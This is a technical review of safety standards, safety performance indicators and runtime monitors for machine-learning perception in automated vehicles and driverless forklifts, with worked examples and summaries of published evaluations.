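The van has a driver who can correct the system. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is for vehicles in which the driver no longer has this role. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching framework for automated driving, particularly at Levels 3 and 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives while a person stays ready to take over. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, within a limited operating domain.

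According to one public description, TS 5083 extends ISO 26262 to vehicles without a human fallback and includes the principles of ISO 21448. It treats AI algorithms as software components that need safety documents and validation. ISO says that Annex B of TS 5083 applies PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. These public descriptions don't cover what TS 5083 requires during operation.

A Level 4 van has no driver to brake when it overlooks a pedestrian, so the manufacturer loses both a safeguard and a record of the miss. But it can collect other data. ISO 21448 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a state that reduces risk when a vehicle cannot complete its trip, such as standing at the roadside. The manufacturer can count how often its vans enter this state and why. If it employs remote assistants, they leave another record each time they help a van out of difficulty.

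Automated driving can also make the cause of an error harder to isolate. In an end-to-end system, one learned model turns sensor data into driving commands, and it may have no separate person detector whose misses an analyst could count. The manufacturer might then have to judge the driving itself, for example by how closely the van passes people. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the British self-driving developer Wayve, note that the safety of such a system is difficult to justify by standards alone because validated standards are lacking.

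### Whether companies apply PAS 8800

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 18 professionals about applying PAS 8800 in software development for vehicles. Twelve of them, with an average of 21 years of experience, described current practice and its difficulties. The researchers used these answers to build guides that show where AI tools could help with conformance and where people must stay involved. The other six interviewees then evaluated the guides. Two-thirds of the first group and half of the second worked in Sweden.

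Some interviewees had heard of PAS 8800 or read it, but the researchers found no formal use of it. Companies had no established framework for conforming to it. The researchers suggest this is because no law requires conformance and the document is likely to change. A company that builds its processes around the first edition may soon have to rebuild them.

Interviewees found conformance difficult throughout development, partly because software changes so often. One said "It just doesn't make sense" to update the safety case for thousands of releases. In his experience, auditors are usually reasonable and accept evidence that a company is doing some of the work. He also said companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires. The thesis cites an earlier report that updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take more than two weeks. If every update took that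 long, a manufacturer that released software weekly would always have a safety case at least two versions out of date, and the periodic re-evaluation in clause 14 would examine an argument about software the vans no longer run.

The study is weaker evidence about monitoring in service. The researchers chose five clauses of PAS 8800 for the second round and did not include clause 14. Because so few people had worked with PAS 8800, the researchers also relied on experience with ISO 26262, which has no equivalent of some of PAS 8800's AI requirements. They did not observe development or inspect any safety documents. They picked many participants for their knowledge of safety standards, and other people probably know PAS 8800 less well, so the low level of adoption is the more reliable finding. It is still unclear how these companies monitor their vehicles, with or without PAS 8800.

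### The revision of PAS 8800

On 10 February 2026, ISO registered proposals to replace the document with a new edition in at least two parts, with definitions and concepts in Part 1 and general requirements in Part 2 (ISO, 2026). Both parts were to remain Publicly Available Specifications, which ISO can produce quickly for a fast-moving field.

ISO soon changed the plan. On 3 March, it listed *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) as a preliminary item for a full International Standard, and on 16 March it abandoned the earlier version of Part 2. It registered the new Part 2 and its companion, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026), as projects on 7 October 2026. At this stage, numbered 20.00, the committee does not yet have a draft to vote on, so publication is probably still years away.

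Part 2 is to contain the AI safety life cycle and requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO's scope does not mention operation. If Part 2 requires monitoring but leaves the measures for drift to a later part on machine learning, manufacturers may have to wait longer for the part most relevant to their detectors.

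Examples of how to apply PAS 8800 may arrive sooner, because ISO began a technical report on automotive use cases in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) already works through an object-detection function, but it covers only some of the requirements.

### The four documents compared

Like IEC 61508, all four documents are voluntary in themselves. ISO 26262 has the most practical force because manufacturers often expect their suppliers to follow it. PAS 8800 has no comparable status yet. The UN regulation on automated driving can impose legal duties in countries that apply it.

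In the table, an asterisk marks entries that rest on secondary accounts or on inference from headings.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/TS 5083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A malfunction in an electrical or electronic system* | Hazardous behaviour from an insufficiency or foreseeable misuse | A scheduled review, or field data that contradict the assurance argument* | A safety problem in automated driving, with or without a malfunction* |
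| Data | Reports of malfunctions in the field* | Whatever the "topics for observation" cover, including incidents without a fault* | Data on the AI system and its surroundings* | No public description |
| Review interval | No public figure | No public figure | "Periodic", with no public figure | No public description |
| Required action | Investigate and correct the malfunction* | Evaluate and resolve the issue | Re-evaluate the argument, reduce the risk and, where needed, retrain and reapprove* | No public description for operation; Annex B applies PAS 8800 |
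| Binding force | Voluntary, but widely expected in the supply chain | Voluntary International Standard | Voluntary specification, under revision | Voluntary technical specification |

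## Turning the claims of a safety case into measured indicators

The public parts of ISO/PAS 8800 direct a manufacturer to collect field data and re-evaluate its safety case, but do not explain how to choose data that could prove a claim wrong. The more specific American standard, UL 4600, ties individual claims to measurements with limits, so that a measurement outside its limit counts against a particular claim.

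UL issued the first edition in April 2020 for light vehicles (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020). The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), added trucks and is still the latest. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it fits a driverless forklift better than a van with a driver.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls its measurements safety performance indicators (SPIs). In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), the safety engineers Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane made the definition more precise because people could apply the earlier one to figures that had little to do with safety. Under their definition, an SPI needs a measured metric, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that depends on how the two compare. If the metric is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false, and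 they call this an SPI violation.

For the forklifts, the claim is that the detector finds people in time for a safe stop. The metric is the rate of late stops, where a late stop leaves less than half a metre between the truck and the person. The threshold is two late stops per 10,000 operating hours. The fleet operates for a million hours a year, so the threshold allows 200 late stops a year, or about 17 a month. If the fleet makes 25 late stops in March, the rate is three per 10,000 hours, and the company has evidence against the claim. But a single month can exceed 17 by chance, so the company needs a statistical rule for how much data to collect before it decides.

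The company has to pool the data from all its trucks. One truck works about 417 hours a month, so a single late stop gives it a rate of 24 per 10,000 hours, twelve times the threshold, even if its detector is no worse than the others. Koopman and Kane make the same point with a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. When a vehicle has such an incident, only the fleet's history can show whether it was the one incident allowed or part of a trend. An SPI therefore differs from a runtime monitor, which has to act on one truck within half a second.

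A good SPI result proves less than a bad one. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) points out that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. For example, the detector may be poor at finding people in a particular aisle, but the SPI would not reveal this if nobody walked there this month.

Every other performance figure is a key performance indicator (KPI) in Koopman and Kane's terms. Their example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with its crash rate. Average accuracy is also a KPI, although it is easier to mistake for a safety figure. It doesn't show whether the detector's misses are spread out or consecutive, which can determine whether the truck brakes in time. Suppose a person is in view for 50 camera frames, at ten frames a second, and the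 detector finds them in 40, an accuracy of 80%. If it misses every fifth frame, the truck brakes at most a tenth of a second late. If it misses ten frames in a row just as the truck reaches the point where it must brake, the truck brakes a second late, which at 2 m/s is two metres.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator measures something that tends to come before such events, such as the number of people one sensor missed and another found. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not accept a set of SPIs that relies only on lagging indicators.

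For example, the whole forklift fleet would have about one dangerous failure a year at the SIL 2 limit, so a company that counted only injuries could wait years to learn that its detector had become worse. Late stops at their threshold would be about 200 times as frequent as those failures. In the process industry, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that the rate of injuries that keep staff off work does not show whether a plant is heading for a loss of control. It adds that leading metrics do not predict the future either.

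The late-stop threshold therefore assumes that fewer than one late stop in 200 is a dangerous failure, meaning that the truck would have hit the person had they not moved. If the fleet makes 200 late stops a year, it stays within SIL 2 only if that assumption holds. Suppose reviewers find three dangerous failures among the 200 late stops in a year's recordings. To bring the expected number down to one, the company would have to cut the threshold to about 67 late stops a year, or 0.67 per 10,000 hours. UL 4600 highly recommends this kind of check, in which engineers compare predictions based on leading metrics with later results from lagging metrics and recalibrate.

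Late stops can be leading or lagging indicators, depending on the claim. They come before injuries, but they are also failures of the safety function, and Ratiu and colleagues class system-level near misses as lagging indicators. By that standard, the company still needs an indicator that gives earlier warning, which it can find among the assumptions behind the claim.

### From a claim to an indicator

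The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, starts from those assumptions. Someone has to monitor any assumption that the system's safety depends on and that could fail in service. The guidance gives the example of a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light. York's current method for building safety cases doesn't take this step further, because it covers only the work before deployment (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*).

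Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) give the fullest account of how to choose indicators, in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. They go through the safety case element by element and ask what could happen in service to defeat each one. They record each answer as a "challenge claim", along with the evidence that would show it had come true. For each piece of evidence, they define what to monitor, how to judge it, and what result should trigger a response.

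One example is a self-driving car's object detector. Its safety case claims that the tests represent the conditions in which the car drives. The challenge to this claim is that real conditions differ, so the indicators track properties of the camera images, such as light levels, and the trigger is an image outside the range of the tests. Other triggers are much simpler, such as a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months or an unapproved software version. Listing these alongside the others is useful because checking records takes little effort and can reveal a problem before the detector makes a mistake.

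The table applies the method to the forklifts. All the figures are invented.

| Claim or assumption | What would prove it false | Measurement | Threshold | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds people in time for a safe stop | Trucks stop too close to people | Late stops, from a laser scanner and stored images | 2 per 10,000 hours across the fleet | Safety manager, with the detector's supplier |
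| Trucks work in at least 100 lux of light | Trucks work in darker aisles | Light sensor on each truck | 1% of operating hours | Warehouse manager |
| Trucks travel at no more than 2 m/s | A truck goes faster | Speed setting and logged speed | No trucks | Maintenance manager |
| Every truck runs the approved detector | A truck runs another version | Version number at the start of each shift | No trucks | Software team |

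The detector leaves no record of the people it misses, so the first row needs another source of information. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the example of counting missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, but they don't explain how the fleet would detect the misses. Here, a laser scanner records an event whenever the gap in front of the truck falls below half a metre, whether or not the truck stops. The scanner can't tell a person from a pallet, so a reviewer has to look at the images. It would also record an event at every pallet in the bays where trucks pick up loads, so the company would probably ignore those bays, and any late stops there would go uncounted.

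The threshold is above zero because people sometimes step out from behind a rack too close for any truck to stop in time. The company counts these cases too. If it excluded them, someone would have to decide each time whether the detector was to blame, and that person might excuse the detector too readily.

The lighting threshold follows from the first row. Suppose tests with dummies suggest one late stop per 10,000 hours in good light and 50 in light below 100 lux. If the trucks spend a fraction *f* of their hours in poor light, the overall rate per 10,000 hours is (1 − *f*) + 50*f*. It reaches the limit of two when *f* is 1/49, or about 2%. A threshold of 1% gives an expected rate of 1.49, which leaves room for other causes. The company should measure the light with a separate sensor, because a camera adjusts its exposure and can produce a noisier image of normal brightness in a dim aisle.

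A runtime monitor can use the same sensor to slow the truck when it enters a dark aisle. The SPI adds up the hours that trucks across the fleet spend in dark aisles. If the total passes 1%, the assumption about the warehouses is wrong, and the fix may be new lamps rather than a new detector.

The speed row would have shown the change from 2 to 3 m/s on the first day. The late-stop count would also have shown it, but only after trucks had come too close to people.

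Naming who responds is harder when several companies share the work. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list fleet owners, service centres, manufacturers and private owners as possible sources of data for a car, and they want one responsible organisation to collate it. When a trigger occurs, that organisation assesses how it affects every part of the safety case that refers to it. The organisation then either documents a rebuttal, for instance that a second sensor made up for the misses, or takes action such as lowering the speed limit. The top claim of the safety case should also include any restriction while it lasts. If the forklifts may not enter the dim aisles, the claim becomes that they are safe outside those aisles.

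Each indicator in this method has a stated reason, which is better than measuring whatever data happen to be available. But Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated the method with a simplified example and left trials by independent engineers and observation in operation for later. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, similarly derived safety performance indicators from objections, for a function that helps cars through roadworks. Neither example shows how many false claims such indicators would detect in a working fleet.

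### The argument for relying on indicators

A company that relies on SPIs is making another safety claim, that they will reveal a problem in time. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, wrote this claim out as a reusable argument. It requires that the SPIs cover the safety case well enough, that staff collect and analyse violations in time, and that the response works. The response can change the safety case, the way the fleet operates, or the system.

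They then raised eleven challenge claims against their own argument. Some concern coverage, since a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI. Others concern time, since an SPI violation may come too late for anyone to respond before a loss, or analysts may not find its cause.

They propose eight "meta-SPIs" to check whether the other SPIs are working. One detects losses that occur without a warning from any lower-level SPI. Another detects a repeated violation that occurs before anyone has finished analysing the last one. For the forklifts, the lighting SPI might be violated again in April before the March report is written, a sign that the company is falling behind and should restrict the trucks at once. A third detects violations that continue after the supposed correction.

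These are good questions for an assessor to ask, and a company can answer most of them from dated records. Ratiu and colleagues call the work an initial step and have not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

### Dynamic safety cases

In the simplest arrangement, an engineer revises the safety case after a violation. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015 for a closer connection, in which monitoring results update the argument or the confidence in it. This could help when software changes faster than anyone can rewrite its safety case, a problem that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's interviewees described.

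*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an illustrative example in which a neural network helps an aircraft follow the centre line while taxiing. A safeguard must disengage the network if it loses the line. The safeguard fails eight times in 32 flight tests, so the estimated chance that it works is 24/32, or 0.75. In service, operators let the network stay engaged for longer to free the runway sooner. Judged by its original requirement, the safeguard then fails in four of ten taxi operations. Adding these results to the test results lowers the estimate to (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 0.71.

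The new value then goes into a model of how events and safeguards combine to cause an accident. Together with a revised estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, it raises the probability of running off the side of the runway by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk stays in the "low" category, so someone who looked only at categories would see no change. If the operators then also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to about fifteen times the original value and exceeds the approved limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

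Denney and Pai call this "practical drift". Staff relax one safeguard after another to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and the risk grows unnoticed. It differs from data drift, which is a change in a model's inputs, and concept drift, which is a change in the right answers to them. Denney and Pai insist that the metric stay the same when operations change, so that practical drift can be detected. If the forklift company raised the speed limit and at the same time redefined a late stop as one within 30 centimetres, the figures might look steady while the trucks came closer to people.

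AdvoCATE, a tool for writing safety cases, includes a preliminary version of this approach. It imports measurements, calculates the indicators and displays them in green or red beside the claims they affect. So far it passes only average values through the risk model and leaves out their uncertainty, an omission that matters when an estimate is based on only 32 tests.

Most monitoring schemes report only whether a constraint was violated, as *CUBICS* (2026) observes. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, replace this with a number that changes gradually. They divide the opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to one. After *r* good observations and *s* bad ones, *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Uncertainty therefore falls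 as observations accumulate. Ten good observations and no bad ones give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a driving simulator with a network that detects traffic cones. In earlier tests, the network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. During the simulated drives, a monitor checked camera frames in groups of ten and counted a violation whenever the network missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. After each group, the monitor updated the belief in the performance claim. Frames without violations raised belief slowly, while violations immediately moved part of it to disbelief. In one scene, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and belief dropped before slowly recovering.

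The method worked as intended, but the details of the monitor matter more than the formula. A network that missed two of every five cones in every frame would never violate the SPI, so the calculated confidence in it would increase. Frames without cones count as good observations, so an hour on an empty road would also increase the confidence in cone detection. The formula assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although frames taken a second apart show nearly the same scene. Herd and Heinemann plan to drop that assumption, and they acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. The simulator also had the position of every cone, which a car on the road would not have.

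*DRSPI* (Diaz and Woon, 2022) pairs each SPI with a mechanism that changes the vehicle's behaviour when the indicator gets worse, until the claim holds again. Because this mechanism acts on the running vehicle, it needs the same evidence of reliability as any other safety function. For changes between releases, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies the parts of a safety case that an update affects. This could save engineers from reviewing the whole document each time.

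*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three problems at larger scale, namely the volume of data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically, and the lack of common standards for doing so. The cone and taxiing examples show that the calculations can work, but neither comes from a fleet in service. For now, it seems sensible to let software update the numbers and have people decide whether to accept a revised safety case. Herd and Heinemann expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries with a record of decisions over a live stream of signals.

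### Arbitrary and easy thresholds

UL 4600 requires thresholds but doesn't supply them. According to UL, the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk. This is reasonable for a document that covers many products, but it means the company under assessment chooses the thresholds used to test its own safety claims.

Even careful researchers choose thresholds that are hard to defend. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the test result. They explain that this rate is still within the safety requirement and so gives early warning, but not why they chose 10% rather than 5% or 30%. Denney and Pai set a range of success rates for the taxiing safeguard that starts at 0.8254, but then allow two failures in ten, a success rate of 0.80, which is just below the range. Neither choice would matter much in an example, but an assessor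 of a real safety case should ask for the calculation behind each threshold.

A company also has reasons to prefer a loose threshold, because a violation can mean an investigation, slower trucks or a halted fleet. A less obvious way to get a good result is to increase the denominator. If the forklift company adds 500,000 hours of night work in empty warehouses, the late-stop rate falls by a third, although the trucks are just as dangerous to anyone they meet. A second indicator that counts late stops per encounter with a person would remove this advantage.

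An average can hide a problem even when nobody intends it to. Suppose the night shift accounts for 10% of hours and has ten late stops per 10,000 hours, while the day shift has 0.5. The fleet average is 1.45, within the limit of two, but the night shift's rate is five times the limit. The company needs separate limits for the conditions that matter, but it has to divide the overall budget among them. This can go wrong, as in Denney and Pai's example, which converts a limit of one runway overrun per million taxi operations to one per 100,000 for a condition that accounts for a tenth of operations. This allocates the entire budget to that condition and leaves no allowance for overruns in any other.

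The best protection is to derive each threshold from the claim above it, as with the 1% for lighting, and to record the reasoning before release so that an assessor can repeat the calculation. Later changes to a threshold should go through the same approval as changes to the system, because loosening a threshold after a violation can make the claim appear to hold again without making anyone safer. Thresholds can also be too strict, since staff learn to ignore one that is violated every week for harmless reasons.

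### Claims that nobody wrote

The main objection to this approach is that safety performance indicators (SPIs) cover only the claims someone thought to write. If no one considered reflective pallet film, the safety case has no claim about it, and the lighting, speed and software indicators will all stay within their limits while the detector fails to detect a person kneeling behind the film.

The late-stop SPI is a broad indicator that counts cases in which a truck comes too close to a person, whatever the reason, so it can catch the effect of the film even if no one anticipated the cause. However, it depends on the scanner detecting the person, and a kneeling person may be below the scanner's beam.

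In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes counting surprises. He borrows the idea from software testing, where engineers have long used the number of new bugs found each week to estimate how many remain. For an autonomous vehicle, a surprise is a gap in the requirements or something in the world that the designers did not know about. Ordinary programming errors do not count, so someone has to analyse each incident before adding it to the total. If surprises become more frequent, either the system has become worse at handling the unknown or its surroundings have changed.

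The forklift company could count the late stops that its known causes don't explain. Suppose there are 14 late stops in June, and investigators trace eight to people stepping out from behind racks and two to a failed lamp, leaving four unexplained. The total is below 17, so the main SPI is satisfied, but if there was only one unexplained stop in May, the company has a reason to look closer.

This count can become an SPI too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases with machine learning, say that developers should explicitly address sources of doubt, including an incomplete safety case. The forklifts' safety case could therefore include the claim that the developers know nearly all the conditions in which the detector fails, with a limit on unexplained late stops. The claim is vague, but exceeding the limit would prove it false.

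The reply only partly answers the objection. A count of surprises can show that the safety case is incomplete, but not what is missing. The count also depends on staff looking for surprises and reporting them, and busy staff may not report the near misses and harmless odd behaviour that Koopman stresses. A low count can therefore mean either a mature system or an inattentive company. An assessor can test for inattention by planting a few known events in the data and checking whether the reviewers find them.

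Even an accurate count of zero surprises only puts an upper limit on their rate. If the fleet runs for 300,000 hours without one, the formula for test hours gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours, which in this fleet could still mean ten surprises a year. Most might be harmless, but the company can't assume that about events it hasn't yet seen.

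## Detecting unsafe inputs and outputs while the system runs

Safety performance indicators are too slow to protect someone who steps in front of a forklift, so protection against a mistake by the person detector must already be on the truck. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes several ways to build this protection. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that current monitors catch some failures well and others hardly at all, and often reject many harmless inputs.

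### Monitor architectures in TR 5469

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, designers can add a back-up function built without AI, limit what the learned component may do, or let several models vote. The back-up takes over when a monitor detects something wrong in the component's inputs, outputs or internal state. The table applies all of these except voting to the forklifts.

| Architecture | What it detects | What it misses | Safe state it needs |
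|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Images that are dark, blurred or unlike the training data | A kneeling person in a clear, ordinary image | A stop or crawl that does not rely on the camera |
| Output check | Implausible results, such as a person who vanishes between two frames | A person the detector never found | Braking as if the person were still there |
| Internal-state check | Unusual activity in the network, or low confidence | Confident mistakes | A stop or crawl that does not rely on the network |
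| Supervisor with limits | Commands outside the limits, such as too high a speed for the free space ahead | Dangers that its own sensor does not pick up | A speed from which the truck can still stop |
| Switch to a back-up | Nothing by itself, since a monitor has to trigger it | Whatever that monitor misses | A back-up that can take over at the truck's current speed |

TR 5469 notes that the monitor of a moving system must act while the system can still reach a safe state. Suppose the forklift's fallback is to crawl at 0.5 m/s, guided only by a laser scanner. If the forklift is moving at 2 m/s, it travels one metre during its half-second reaction time and another 0.94 metres while braking to that speed. If the monitor raises the alarm when a person is 1.5 metres away, the forklift is still moving at 1.4 m/s when it reaches them.

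The monitor's computing time also counts. *ReAP* (2026) compares failure monitors on robots that fold cloth, stack plates and pick up cubes, and lists running times from 10 to 776 milliseconds. The slowest would exceed the forklift's half second before the brakes received any signal.

Engineers sometimes call the supervisor a safety cage. On the forklift, conventional software could use the laser scanner to measure the free distance *d* and cap the speed *v* so that the stopping distance, *v*/2 + *v*²/4 metres, never exceeds *d*. The cap is 2 m/s with two metres free and 0.73 m/s with half a metre. It protects a person the network has missed, provided the scanner detects them and the brakes perform as assumed.

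The scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, though, so the truck would move very slowly through every crowded aisle. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component until the whole system behaves like the limiter, leaving little reason to use the network. For more complicated machines, it suggests barrier functions, a method from control theory for calculating the states from which a conventional controller can still keep the machine safe. These sets are usually conservative too.

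A forklift also needs to detect when it is leaving its operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a system may detect the boundary too late, report a crossing that hasn't happened, or switch back and forth when conditions stay close to the limit. They recommend a margin and a delay. For example, if the safety case assumes at least 100 lux, the forklifts might slow down below 120 lux and speed up again only after the light has stayed above 140 lux for five seconds.

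Handing control to a person is a poor safe state for a moving forklift. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking over. Someone who rarely intervenes may also be out of practice. The forklift should therefore stop before calling an operator.

### Out-of-distribution detection

According to TR 5469, limits on individual inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when a system has many inputs. Every pixel in an image can have an ordinary value even when the scene is new. Out-of-distribution detection therefore flags combinations of values unlike those in the training data.

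One common method uses the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is a short list of numbers that describe the new input, such as an image's brightness and contrast, and *μ* is the list of their averages over the training data. The covariance matrix *Σ* records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The monitor flags the input if *D* exceeds a threshold *t*.

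Suppose brightness and contrast have a correlation of 0.8 in the forklifts' training images, so bright images usually have high contrast. A new image is one standard deviation above average in brightness but one below in contrast. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the combination is rare, so *D* is 3.2. If both values were one standard deviation above average, *D* would be 1.05.

If the two numbers follow a normal distribution, the share of ordinary images above the threshold *t* is *e*^(−*t*²/2). A threshold of 3 flags the unusual image but also 1.1% of ordinary ones, which at ten frames a second is about 400 false flags an hour on each truck. Raising *t* to 4.6 reduces false flags to about one an hour, but the unusual image is no longer flagged.

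The company could instead wait for three flagged frames in a row. This takes 0.2 seconds of the half second available, and the benefit is limited because neighbouring frames look alike, so false flags tend to come in bursts.

### The Infineon and Fraunhofer motor-control study

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four such detectors on an electric motor. A neural network replaces the motor's physical position sensor and estimates the rotor's angle from currents and voltages. The researchers, from the chipmaker Infineon and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, simulated how errors in the angle affect the motor's speed and chose a cautious error limit of 3 degrees. They considered the network robust to a disturbance if at least 95% of its estimates stayed within that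 limit.

They disturbed the inputs with scale errors, constant offsets, random noise, time shifts, short spikes, missing values and frozen values. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, and another used the diagonal distance, a variant that needs less computation. The other two estimated how common similar inputs were in the training data, one with smooth curves (kernel density estimation) and one with histograms. The table shows the approximate share of inputs that each detector flagged at the strongest disturbance.

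| Disturbance | Desired share | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | High | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | High | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Time shift | High | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Scale error | Low | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Spikes, missing or frozen values | Low | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

No single detector caught every disturbance. The histogram method did best on noise and offsets, but it also flagged most inputs with scale errors, even though the network largely tolerated them. The paper is inconsistent about scale errors, since one passage lists them among the disturbances that a detector should flag. Offsets are more worrying because they could push the network past its error limit even at sizes typical of real current sensors, and the best detector still missed about a third of the inputs at the strongest offset.

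Two choices in the study make its results look better than they are. The researchers tuned the threshold separately for each disturbance, but a detector in service needs a threshold before anyone knows which disturbance will occur. They also accepted that the detectors did not respond to missing and frozen values, because the network stayed robust to them. But those disturbances affected only about 1% of the test data, so the network could have been wrong on every disturbed input and still met a 95% criterion.

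Scholz and colleagues recommend adding system-level checks, some of which need no training data. In many three-phase motors, for example, the three currents must add up to zero, so if each current has its own sensor, a constant offset in one sensor is easy to detect.

### Missed dangers and needless stops

To compare monitors fairly, a tester has to check whether the model was wrong on each input, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can be dangerous. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) introduced three measures that do this. In their simplest form, the safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the result. The residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the result. The availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the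 result.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating domain. The second compared four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, with those of the training data. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

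| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal state | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the network's errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The network was wrong on 24% of the rejected images, hardly more than its overall error rate of 20%, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught almost as many errors. The internal-state monitor was more selective, as the network was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected.

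The order of the monitors changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With a medium level of one kind of blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of that. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

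In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) addressed the forklifts' problem more directly by training a monitor to predict when a detector will miss a person. Without a monitor, their detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of 2,693 everyday photographs. Three out-of-distribution methods raised this only to 65.1–65.5% in the images they accepted, because most misses happened in familiar scenes. The new monitor, which learned from examples of the detector's failures and used features from a separate image model, raised the figure to 84.5%, with false alarms on 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

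This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in images that the monitor had accepted. The benefit was smaller in photographs with rain, snow or fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The method has to run two large networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the effect on reaction time to later work.

When dangerous misses are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can cause many needless stops for each miss the monitor catches. Suppose the forklifts' detector misses one person in 10,000, or 100 in a million encounters a year. If the monitor causes one false alarm per operating hour and the fleet runs a million hours a year, the trucks make a million needless stops. That is 10,000 stops per miss, even if the monitor catches all 100. The right alarm threshold therefore depends on what the truck does after an alarm, and the company could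 accept far more false alarms if each one only slowed the truck for a few seconds.

### Confident mistakes

TR 5469 calls a failure silent when a classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Designers can estimate uncertainty by using the network's own confidence score, repeating the calculation with random parts of the network switched off (dropout), or comparing several separately trained networks (an ensemble). With the last two methods, the result is uncertain if the answers vary a lot.

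Confidence scores need calibration, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. A calibration based on last year's images may no longer be accurate under new lamps. Missed people are even harder to handle, because without a detection the software has nothing to score.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tried a monitor that checks the detector's outputs over time. They wrote a safety rule in a formal language and generated the monitor's code from it. The rule requires any pedestrian the detector recognises within 30 metres to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

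The monitor was tested in a driving simulator with 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones that included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without warning in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because someone it had been tracking had disappeared.

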